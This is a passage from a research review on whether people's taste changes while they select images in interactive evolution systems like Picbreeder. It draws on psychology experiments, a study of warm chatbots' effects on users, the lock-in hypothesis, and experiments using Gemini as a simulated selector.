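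The similarity of the pictures also matters. Scrambling the order made no significant difference with varied photographs. But when people rated 75 sunsets, or 75 shots of one model in one outfit, each rating tended to move towards the one they had just given. Average ratings also fell by about 0.2 points when people saw the sunsets again, and rose by about 0.1 for the fashion shots. Pictures on a Picbreeder menu are usually siblings, so they are probably more like the sunsets than the varied photographs. A user who has become slightly bored with a whole family of pictures may still like the same one best.

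Over longer periods, people's rankings change more than one might expect. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) asked 76 people, from small children to the very old, to rank four sets of eight paintings or photographs, and to rank them again two weeks later. Even undergraduates, the most stable group, moved each picture by an average of about 1.1 places. Children aged three to six moved each picture by about 2.1 places, not far short of the 2.6 that random ranking would produce. But people ranked each set only once per visit, so we don't know how much their rankings would have differed if they had repeated them after ten minutes.

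Mühlbauer and Rolke, in *How to Measure Beauty?*, report more stability. They had people judge the beauty of chairs ten times, either by rating them or by comparing pairs. Each person's repeated judgments correlated strongly, and Mühlbauer and Rolke conclude that opinions of beauty don't change substantially over time. The strong correlations are evidence against constant change in taste, though they don't rule out a small drift. However, the participants only looked at pictures and didn't spend a session breeding them.

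### What Picbreeder's records leave out

Picbreeder has records of people breeding pictures, but they are hard to use as evidence about taste. Secretan and colleagues report that users evolved a published image for an average of 20.31 generations in a single session, with a median of 11. That average is only about 13% of the 151.16 generations behind the average image, most of which came from its 9.75 earlier series. Users had branched 88.1% of the images from earlier work, so much of the change along a lineage may come from different people selecting rather than from one person's taste changing.

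However, the number of earlier series isn't the number of people, because many users contributed repeatedly to the same lineage. One user published over 2,500 of the site's roughly 7,500 images, and visitors published another 15.5% anonymously. To look for drift, a researcher would have to follow one registered user through many sessions. Even then, a move from faces to landscapes could reflect a change of goal rather than of taste.

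The published statistics also leave out intermediate images and any series that a user abandoned. Users would tend to abandon series they came to dislike and publish those they liked more and more. Someone who looked only at published images might therefore conclude that people grow fond of what they breed, even if nobody's taste had changed.

### Favourites from a shuffled set

In *Deep Interactive Evolution*, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018) did show people their earlier choices again. Their program breeds the inputs to an image generator, a neural network trained to produce realistic shoes, faces or chairs. The user selects any number of the 20 images in each menu and sets the size of the mutations. The program then combines the selections and adds some completely new images.

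Bontrager and colleagues asked sixteen volunteers to recreate a particular shoe and then a face of their choice, using at least ten generations for each. They then shuffled all the shoes each volunteer had selected and asked the volunteer to pick the best one, and did the same with the faces. On average, the favourite shoe had appeared 0.56 of the way through the run and the favourite face 0.79, where 1 is the final generation.

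The shoe favourites were scattered across the generations. Many volunteers found their shoe within a few generations and kept going only because the instructions required ten. Their later selections were nearly identical, and Bontrager and colleagues describe the final pick as mostly a random guess, so the scatter doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds about what they liked. The face favourites came late, probably because the faces were still getting closer to the target.

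Shuffling was a good precaution, since volunteers couldn't simply choose the last image in a row. However, the shuffled sets contained only images the volunteers had already selected, so they couldn't change their minds about the ones they had rejected. They also made the final choice only once, so there is no way to estimate how often they would have contradicted themselves a minute later.

The study is more useful for showing that selections can change while the goal stays fixed. More than half the volunteers began by collecting separate traits, picking one face for its hair and another for its profile. Once the program had combined these traits in a single image, these volunteers stopped selecting for individual traits and looked for the best version of the whole face. Each volunteer was trying to copy the same photograph throughout, but if we saw only the selections, we might think they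 had lost interest in traits such as hair.

### Designers who noticed a change

People sometimes say that their standards changed while they were selecting. In *Elegant Object-oriented Software Design via Interactive, Evolutionary Computation*, Simons and Parmee (2012) had seven people with experience of software design, including Simons, rate evolving designs for elegance from one to five stars. They gave 1,942 ratings over 149 runs. Four of the seven commented on the experience, and one of these, a lecturer with ten years' experience, felt that her "judgment values altered during the course of a run", especially with the more complicated designs.

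This is a direct report of taste changing during selection, but it comes from one person. She also said she was uneasy about judging elegance at all, so she may have been working out what the word meant to her. Another participant got so absorbed in watching the results change that she thought she had lost sight of the task's aim. A third doubted that he had really judged elegance.

Simons and Parmee suggest that such inconsistency may explain some of the variation in the ratings. Their data can't confirm this, because the program normally showed a newly evolved design each time. They also found that the average rating for each measure of elegance changed only slowly after about 50 generations. This doesn't show that judgment was stable, because each average included every earlier rating in the run, so new ratings had less and less effect on it.

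Other researchers have noticed similar behaviour and interpreted it differently. *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution* (2020), on a tool for designing game dungeons, reports that novices want to try many ideas, so their "preferences and intentions change in very short periods". Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, say that real users typically pick solutions that seem to contradict their earlier picks. They represent these contradictions as noise in a simulated user, although they also expect people to revise their original requirements as they explore. A novice who tries a maze and then an open hall may have changed their intention between the two.

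Tiredness could also produce contradictory picks. *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024) reports that people spent longest on the designs in the first interaction and mostly agreed that they had paid more attention at the start. They may have sped up because they lost interest or because they got better at reading the designs. If tired people answer more randomly, they will contradict themselves more within a short block as well as between blocks, which a researcher can measure. If tiredness pushes them consistently towards simpler designs, it will look much more like a change in taste, and the researcher will need to compare them with people who are equally tired for some other reason.

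### The same picture with a different score

Ratings can change even when the order of preference doesn't. In *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006) assume that people rate each candidate relative to the others in its generation. A picture that gets five stars in an early generation may get three later because the other pictures have improved. A program that learns from both ratings would treat the difference as noise.

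They correct for this by using pictures that appear in two successive generations. Let f be the rating that a user gives, and suppose that l pictures carry over from generation i to generation i + 1. The corrected rating F of picture j is

F(j, i+1) = f(j, i+1) − (1/l) Σ [f(k, i+1) − f(k, i)],

where the sum runs over the pictures that carried over. If three such pictures go from 5, 4 and 4 stars to 3, 2 and 2, the average change is −2. The program therefore adds 2 to every rating on the new menu. The three old pictures get their original scores back, and a new picture with five stars scores 7.

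Now suppose that the three pictures go from 5, 4 and 3 stars to 2, 4 and 3. The average change is −1, so the corrected ratings are 3, 5 and 4. The first picture now ranks below two that it used to outrank, which a shift in the whole scale can't explain. This is a possible reversal, though it could still be an error.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often either pattern occurs. They tested the correction with mathematical functions in place of users, then with five women who searched a collection of fashion pictures for images that looked light, heavy or energetic. The corrected program found more satisfactory pictures than a program that didn't try to predict ratings. This suggests the whole system was useful, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction or show that anybody's taste was stable.

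A shift of the whole scale matters less in reward modelling, which usually relies on comparisons.

### Repeated choices about kidney patients

The most thorough test of changing preferences considered here concerns moral judgments. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes, and years of life a transplant would add.

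Each session took about 22 minutes and contained 60 choices. Participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. To make these pairs harder to recognise, the researchers randomised the order of the features and which patient was on the left. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The analysis covers only the 404.

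For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues measured how often a participant's answers differed from the one that participant gave most often. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

These percentages include both error and change. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times would score 20%, whether the two exceptions came at random or both came in the last session. The design repeats pairs within each session as well as across sessions, so it could provide the baseline that a test of drift needs, but Keswani and colleagues combine the two kinds of repeat in one score.

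They argue that the inconsistency isn't just random noise, because it was greater when people found the choice difficult, used more features or took longer to decide. But the link with difficulty could occur without any change in preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts more contradictions when two scores are close.

Their second measure is better at separating change from noise. For each participant, they fitted a separate model to the answers from each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Because two models will sometimes agree by chance, they calculated

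agreement = (observed − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.6.

Agreement between the models from two sessions fell as the time between the sessions increased, with a correlation of −0.12. A constant amount of noise would make the models differ, but no more after eight days than after two. The fall is therefore some evidence of real change, though the effect is small. It could also come mainly from the first session, when people were still working out how to approach the task, because pairs of sessions that are far apart are more likely to include the first one.

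Keswani and colleagues also divided participants into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median on each measure.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | Participants | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in the same way, but began with more complex models |
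| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Changed the weights of the features considerably |

The 196 people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features. They may have been saving effort, or practice may have helped them discover what they cared about. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures may have kept changing their minds about what mattered, but random answers would also make the estimated weights vary between sessions. This group answered faster than the 55 people in the group above it in the table, which may mean they thought less about each choice.

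The researchers then trained a neural network on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors as the number of questions since training increased. The trend for the second session fell just short of significance. Constant noise wouldn't produce such a trend, but increasingly careless answers could. Keswani and colleagues accept that they can't tell from choices alone why someone's preferences changed, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

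The figure of 6% to 20% shouldn't be used to estimate how often taste in pictures changes. The participants were mostly considering a new moral problem, and they could make their answers more consistent by adopting a rule, such as always saving the most years of life. People seldom have such a rule for pictures. The participants also had a full description of every patient, so they weren't discovering what a program could produce, and their choices didn't affect which patients they saw next. The study looked for changes over days, whereas a session of interactive evolution usually lasts one sitting.

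Keswani and colleagues' method of hiding repeated patients would transfer to picture breeding more easily than their numerical results. Researchers could hide repeated pairs of pictures in a breeding session and analyse repeats within a block separately from repeats between blocks.

### Showing people their early menus again

An experiment along these lines could test directly whether taste changes during selection:

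1. Participants breed pictures for three generations. The program then shows them 40 pairs from those early menus and asks which picture in each pair they like better. Each pair appears twice, among other pairs and with the sides swapped.
2. The researchers assign participants at random to three groups. For the next half hour, one group continues breeding, another picks favourites from menus of unrelated photographs, and the third waits.
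3. The program shows everybody the same 40 pairs again, twice each, mixed with new ones. Nobody tells the participants that they have seen some of these pictures before.
4. Finally, the program shows the three early menus again with the pictures in new positions, and asks which ones the participants would breed from now.

The repeats within each block would measure error before and after the half hour. Call these error rates e₁ and e₂. If no preferences changed, answers from the two blocks would disagree with probability

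e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁).

If tiredness raises the error rate from 10% to 20%, the expected disagreement between blocks is 26%. If the observed disagreement is also 26%, tiredness explains all of it. If it is 40%, the same reasoning as before implies that about 29% of the preferences reversed.

The group that waits would show how much people's answers change with time and repeated questions. The group that looks at photographs would also make many choices, so it should be about as tired as the breeding group. If the breeding group has clearly more reversals than both other groups, something about breeding those pictures probably changed people's taste. The next step would be to test whether repeated exposure was responsible.

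With an error rate of 10% in both blocks, disagreement would rise from 18% to about 24% if one preference in ten changed. If each group had 100 people and their answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be just under one percentage point. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger, but an experiment of this size should still have a reasonable chance of detecting the change.

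The last step would help separate taste from goals and knowledge. Someone who had only learned what the early pictures could turn into might choose differently from the old menus but give the same answers about the pairs.

Researchers could repeat the pairs a week later to see whether any change lasted. Pugach and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately shifted people's preferences for faces and landscapes, and the shifts had disappeared after a week. If the same happened here, a reward model fitted to choices from the end of a session would describe a taste the person no longer had.

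## How far do a system's outputs change the selector's taste?

If people who breed pictures reverse more preferences than people who wait, the cause could be seeing the pictures or picking among them. In a median-length Picbreeder session, the user sees about 165 images and makes at least 11 picks. Psychologists have studied these two effects separately for more than half a century, mostly in experiments where a person's choices don't affect what they see next.

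### Seeing more of the same

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, ideographs and photographs of men's faces up to 25 times each. They tended to rate an item more favourably the more often they had seen it, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* explains that Zajonc aimed to vary only the number of showings.

Familiarity is harder to separate from quality with well-known paintings, because publishers may reproduce the best ones most often. Cutting (2003) counted how often 132 Impressionist pictures appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries, then showed 166 students the pictures in pairs. The students preferred the more common picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had seen much less Impressionist art, showed no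 such preference.

Cutting then tried to undo the effect. At the start of 21 lectures, a new class saw a dozen or so of the pictures for two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the class saw the rarer picture in each of 51 pairs four times and the more common one once. When 116 of these students compared the pairs, 12 to 84 days after seeing the pictures, they chose the more common one 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the earlier students on the same pairs. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the more common picture's average lead over the rarer one falls from about +0.28 to −0.08, so a reward model fitted to the earlier class would slightly favour the wrong pictures for the later class.

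The classes took the course two years apart and Cutting didn't assign students to them at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, preference for the more common picture fell in 41 of the pairs, and a few seconds of viewing had an effect that lasted at least 12 days.

Exposure can also make people like pictures less. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe repeatedly showing people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called a crime against aesthetics. People came to like Kinkade's paintings less, but not Millais's. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that people came to like Millais's paintings more.

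Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. The evidence for this is thin, because they compared only two painters, Kinkade and Millais, who differ in many ways besides quality. For a follow-up, they considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose work a critic had linked with deliberate badness, but they dropped the paintings because they had started to like them. Leaving out bad art that the researchers come to like makes an experiment more likely to find that exposure doesn't increase people's liking for bad art.

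Boredom could also explain a fall in liking. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor account, in which people like something more as they get used to it, then less as they tire of it. People may tire of simple images sooner, and the mere exposure effect seems somewhat weaker for paintings than for other things people look at. A Picbreeder user who sees 15 siblings on every menu might get bored quickly, as people did when they rated the same sunsets twice.

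Nearly every Picbreeder image is new to the user, so exposure to earlier images matters mainly if it changes how people judge new ones. Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Taste in Art*, found some evidence that it does. People rated abstract artworks before and after a lecture. A lecture that included images of histological stains, which are coloured tissue slices viewed under a microscope, raised ratings for some kinds of abstract art, even though the stains weren't art and the audience hadn't been asked to judge them. A lecture on art history raised ratings generally, and a lecture without pictures, on town history, had no effect. An image generator with a recognisable style might affect its users' taste in a similar way to the stains.

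A selector also has to judge the images, which may change their taste more than seeing the images does. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, viewers with little knowledge of art came to like difficult portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they only became familiar with them. *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories* reports that training people to reflect on kinds of art they didn't much like made them like that art more and look at it for longer. The same training didn't change how much they liked their favourite kind. A user's taste may therefore change more if they study each menu than if they glance at it, and the change may be greatest for pictures they were unsure about.

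### Liking what one has picked

Picking might change taste even without extra exposure. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced what is now called the free-choice design. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated similarly, then rate everything again. Typically, their rating of the chosen item goes up and their rating of the rejected item goes down. Psychologists call the total movement spreading:

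spreading = (second rating − first rating of the chosen item) + (first rating − second rating of the rejected item).

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Someone who has turned down a good poster can feel better by deciding that it wasn't so good. For over 50 years, researchers took spreading as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences.

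Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that the design can produce spreading when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each rate two posters 5 out of 10. Half of them really value poster A at 6 and B at 4, and the other half the reverse, but their first ratings missed the difference. Everyone then chooses the poster they really prefer. If their second ratings are accurate, the chosen poster rises from 5 to 6 and the rejected one falls from 5 to 4. This produces 2 points of spreading because the choice reveals which way each person's first ratings were wrong.

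Some researchers made this worse by excluding people who chose the item they had first rated lower, about a quarter of participants on average. They then compared the rest with a control group that still included everyone.

Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing between them. A choice can't affect ratings that came before it, but these people still showed spreading. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains that this group can serve as a baseline. Researchers subtract its spreading from that of people who rated the items, chose, and then rated them again, and any remainder is evidence of real change. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* reports that the two groups didn't differ in Chen and Risen's own experiments.

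Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that their assumptions always lead to spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong as stated but can be repaired for a particular case. The older experiments are still in doubt, because the people who rated everything before choosing also showed spreading.

Another solution is to prevent people's existing preferences from guiding the choice. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot et al., 2010) did this with a blind choice between holiday destinations, which people rated before and after choosing. They believed they were choosing, but chance determined which destination they got. Their ratings still changed afterwards. In a control condition, a computer decided for people, who also rated the destinations before and after.

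The change in taste may last for years. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports an experiment in which people rated destinations, chose between similar ones, and then rated them again immediately and three years later. Both times, they rated the chosen destinations higher, but only if they had made the choice themselves, not when a computer had told them which to pick.

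Older results on persistence are mixed. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one experiment with books in which spreading stayed the same from immediately after the choice to 30 minutes later, and another with jobs in which it had disappeared by 90 minutes. Both used the free-choice design, where we would expect stable spreading if people's first ratings were inaccurate and their preferences never changed.

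Overall, experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's problem support a real effect of choice on preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman reached this conclusion in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* by combining the results of such experiments.

However, choosing doesn't change every kind of preference. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large preregistered experiment with real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was obviously better or obviously worse. The researchers assigned the better or worse alternative at random, which let them control whether participants chose or rejected the target without deceiving them. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had previously chosen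 or rejected it.

This is good evidence that choosing a lottery doesn't by itself make people want it more. It is weaker evidence about pictures, because a lottery's prizes and odds are written down, while a person has to work out how much they like a picture. The first choice was also too easy to cause much dissonance. Picking one of 15 similar images is more like choosing between two attractive holiday destinations, so picking an image in Picbreeder probably makes people like it slightly more. A user's picks also determine which kinds of image they see most, so an experiment on picture breeding would have to separate the effects of picking and seeing, for example by sometimes showing people the offspring of images they had rejected.

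### A month of conversations with AI

Experiments on how AI systems change people's preferences mostly involve conversation. The most informative one for this question is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and expressed interest in a relationship. The researchers created the versions by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. They chose this method because users can't easily override it with instructions.

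The table compares relationship-seeking versions with relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Fell from about 11 in the first session to about 4 in the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew over the month |
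| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 at the end | Kirk and colleagues measured this only before and after the month |

Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session among people who had a warm chatbot and rose by 0.19 among those who had a cold one. Over 19 sessions, the original gap narrows by nearly 7 points. Helpfulness ratings stayed steady, which suggests that people weren't getting more negative about everything. A reward model trained on first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later. Kirk and colleagues make this point about AI training in general, since companies usually collect preferences from single interactions.

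This is a problem for stationarity, but it may not be a change in taste. People who talk to the same joking chatbot every weekday may tire of the jokes and enjoy them again after a break, just as the two pictures lose and regain their value. Kirk and colleagues didn't retest people after a break. Each participant also used only one version, so nobody ranked the warm chatbot against the cold one at the beginning and the end.

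The companionship result is closer to a change in preference, because people answered the same question before and after the month. Those given a warm chatbot ended up wanting AI companionship more than those given a cold one, and because the chatbots were assigned at random, their style is the likely cause of the difference. We can't tell from this what people would have wanted with no chatbot.

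In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to their interest in companionship (1.3 points). This suggests that the effect depends on repeated use, but the main group might also have given higher answers because they had just finished their month of conversations. Kirk and colleagues measured that group's intentions at the end of the month and didn't report whether the increase lasted.

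About 23% of people became sadder at the end of conversations, a sign of wanting the chatbot more, while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm chatbot causes one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Four weeks with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

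A moderately warm version of the chatbot produced the most engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship, while people liked the warmest version less. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version with the greatest effect.

Other experiments have found that AI changes people's opinions and judgments. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites Glickman and Sharot's finding that biases can grow as people and AI interact, and work by Jakesch and colleagues showing that writing with a language model can influence people's opinions. The paper criticises much of this research for using artificial laboratory tasks and for testing only how AI influences people, not how the changed people then influence the AI. These findings also concern beliefs rather than tastes.

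Comparable trials with AI-generated images are hard to find. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of ways to tune image generators to human preferences, Yan and Cheng (2026) say that users clarify and revise their goals as they generate and view pictures, but that existing methods usually combine objectives with fixed weights. A revised goal isn't necessarily a change in taste. To test whether a generator changes taste, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two generators with different styles for a month, then have everyone compare the same pictures, including some that neither generator made.

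### What Picbreeder put on its front page

On Picbreeder, users also affected what other users saw. Secretan and colleagues describe a front page with several groups of images. One showed the top-rated images of all time, which needed at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Another showed the images people had branched most often, a third showed recent images with good ratings, and a fourth showed eight random images that changed with each page load. The site also ranked users by how many of their images from the past 120 days had entered the top-rated group, so publishing popular images earned recognition.

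The 763 top-rated images made up about a tenth of the roughly 7,500 images. Each attracted about four times as many branching users as the average image, so together they received about two-fifths of this branching.

Users may have branched these images because they were better or because they were easier to find. An image needed ratings from three people to become top-rated, so it had usually received some attention before it reached the list. If the site recorded which images it showed in the random group, researchers could separate quality from visibility by comparing how often users branched top-rated images and others when they appeared there. If top-rated images still attracted four times as many users per showing, quality would explain most of the difference.

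Ranking can concentrate a community's work even if all the images are equally good. Suppose two pictures appeal equally to everyone, and the front page features whichever one more people have branched. One is a single branch ahead. If four-fifths of users start from the featured picture, it will gain about 80 of the next 100 branches. The site will then have many more descendants of that picture, although nobody's taste has changed and nobody designed the site to favour it.

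For this to narrow users' taste as well, several things have to happen in turn.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Popular images appear on the front page | Follows from the site's design |
| Their position leads more users to branch them | Inferred, since quality could also explain the extra branching |
| Branching produces more images of a similar kind | Seen in published lineages, although some branches end up far from their parents |
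| Users come to like that kind more because they see more of it | Inferred from experiments with paintings, where exposure sometimes lowered liking |
| Users rate similar new images more highly | Inferred |

Cutting proposed a similar cycle for museums, in which curators and publishers show certain paintings often, the public comes to like them, and that approval encourages further showings. The classroom experiment supports the idea that exposure increases liking, but didn't test whether the public's approval affects what museums show.

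The range of images published on Picbreeder doesn't seem to have narrowed very far. The ten most common tags, which included "Face", "Eye" and "Alien", covered only 14.2% of published images. Tags are a rough guide, because users chose their own and might call the same picture a ghost or a creature. The random images and the search function also helped users find less popular pictures.

### The lock-in hypothesis

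Qiu and colleagues describe mathematically how a group could settle permanently on a false belief without anyone intending it. In their hypothesis, this happens because AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people and then learn from the people they have influenced. The AI needs no incentive to influence anyone.

In their model, N − 1 people and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each of them takes a new measurement that contains some random error. The AI also combines its measurements with everyone's current estimates, and people then use the AI's estimate to update their own. Everyone's confidence changes according to

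q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t).

Here q is how confident each of them is in their combined estimate, p is the confidence that their own measurements justify, and W is a table of how much they trust one another. The AI weights each person's confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's by λ₂.

People go wrong because they treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, when it already contains their own. Their measurements come back to them through the AI and they count them again. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

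k = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If k is 0.9, a measurement counts for 0.9 of its original weight on its first return, 0.81 on its second, and so on. Its total weight levels off at ten times what it should be, so new measurements eventually correct the estimate. With 100 people and trust weights of 0.11, k is 1.21. After 20 returns, an old measurement counts about 45 times as much as a new one. Early errors outweigh everything that comes later, and the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if and only if k is at most 1.

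A front page resembles the AI in this model because it combines users' judgments and shows everyone the result. A new user may take a high rating as independent evidence of quality, even though earlier raters may have noticed the image only because it was already on the front page.

The theorem doesn't show that a community's taste will lock in, because the people in the model are estimating a number with a correct value, and there is no correct answer to how much someone should like a picture. The basic version of the model also holds trust constant, while real people may trust a group's opinion less as the group grows, which would keep k down. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions could also prevent lock-in.

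They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, each playing a person with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the models how much to trust the authority, so the result shows how these models follow such instructions, and real users may behave differently.

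Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT, to measure how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also looked at the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models, since the newer version would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates.

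When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07). They call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might, for example, be better at some tasks and lead people to use it for a narrower range of things. People's messages are also only indirect evidence of their values. Someone who stops asking about divorce and prayer, but still asks about elections, may hold the same views on all three as before.

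## Can an AI model stand in for a selector whose taste changes?

An AI model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, normally stay the same while people use it, so picking pictures for a month would not change them. If discovery depends on selectors whose goals change, such a model might make a poor Picbreeder user. When Earle and colleagues used AI models as selectors, most of the resulting archives were less varied than the human one, but a fixed taste is only one possible reason.

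### Gemini in the user's place

Earle and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that takes in pictures as well as text. Each session begins with up to 100 pictures from a shared archive, in groups modelled on Picbreeder's front page. The model picks one to evolve further or starts from scratch. It then picks parents over 20 generations and publishes one picture with a title. Other copies of the model rate the archive's pictures from 1 to 5, and these ratings affect which pictures appear in later sessions. The researchers did six runs per setting, each with 2,000 sessions and a different random seed.

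Each session used a fresh instance of the model, so only the archive carried over between sessions. The researchers fixed the session length because models that could stop early kept publishing minor variations of the same picture.

The model had instructions to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal is fixed but very broad, much like that of a person who sets out to breed some kind of animal.

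Three of the scores compare the contents of the archives. For visual coverage, a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists. A program picks 100 very different pictures from the archive, then measures how far each of the other pictures is from the nearest of the 100. The larger the greatest of these distances, the more widely the archive is spread. Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence descriptions of the pictures. Semantic recall measures how well the archive's best match fits each of 1,824 object names.

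| Selector | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no memory | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.082 |
| Model with one past step (the default) | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Two past steps | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.083 |
| Ten past steps | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.079 |
| Whole session, with an extra request for novelty | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.083 |
| Default, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
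| Default, with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

The default model's choices made the pictures more recognisable, but its archives were barely more varied than those from random choices (a spread of 0.614 against 0.612).

Visual coverage depends heavily on an archive's most unusual pictures. If 1,800 of 2,000 pictures were nearly identical, the archive could still score well as long as the other 200 were very different from one another. There is also only one human archive, so we don't know how much the score would vary between communities of people.

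### Memory and soda cans

More memory didn't steadily improve the model's archives. With no memory, it often published duplicates. Adding one past step made it possible to detect repeats, and visual coverage rose from 0.527 to 0.614.

With ten past steps in the prompt, coverage fell to 0.512, and the archives filled with near-photographic pictures of soda can tops, which hardly appeared at other settings. Earle and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model may have been reinforcing its own aims, because its earlier choices were in the prompt. They also think that long prompts may overload the model. If the first explanation is right, memory made goal switching less likely.

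The rating system probably contributed. On the project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the list of top-rated pictures from one ten-step run consists entirely of can lids, each with an average rating of 5. These ratings put more lids in front of the model in later sessions, much as Picbreeder's front page promoted popular images. A person would probably get bored after seeing many lids, but each new copy of the model rated them with no memory of earlier sessions. For the same reason, the high ratings can't come from a model sticking to an aim it remembered.

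Coverage recovered to 0.595 when the model could see its whole session. But in this condition the researchers also told it to explain how its picture differed from the most similar one in the archive, and not to publish anything redundant or boring. These instructions, rather than the longer memory, may explain the recovery.

### A thousand fixed personalities

Earle and colleagues also had a language model write 1,000 personality traits, such as acting like a bored teenager or searching for the yellow of a lemon rind, and added one at random to each session's prompt. With all 1,000 traits in the pool, visual coverage reached 0.665, about three-quarters of the way from the default model's coverage to the human archive's.

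None of these personalities changed during a session. Across 2,000 sessions, each trait came up only about twice on average, so the improvement came from differences between selectors rather than changes in any one selector's taste.

With only ten personalities, coverage was no better than the default. Each seemed to settle into its own part of the archive, and one searching for the red of terracotta clay published many nearly identical red squares. With 1,000, a session is less likely to find pictures that suit its trait, so it may have to start from one it wouldn't have bred itself. Earle and colleagues hope this mismatch could produce leaps like those people make. Stanley's car began similarly, with an alien face that another user had bred.

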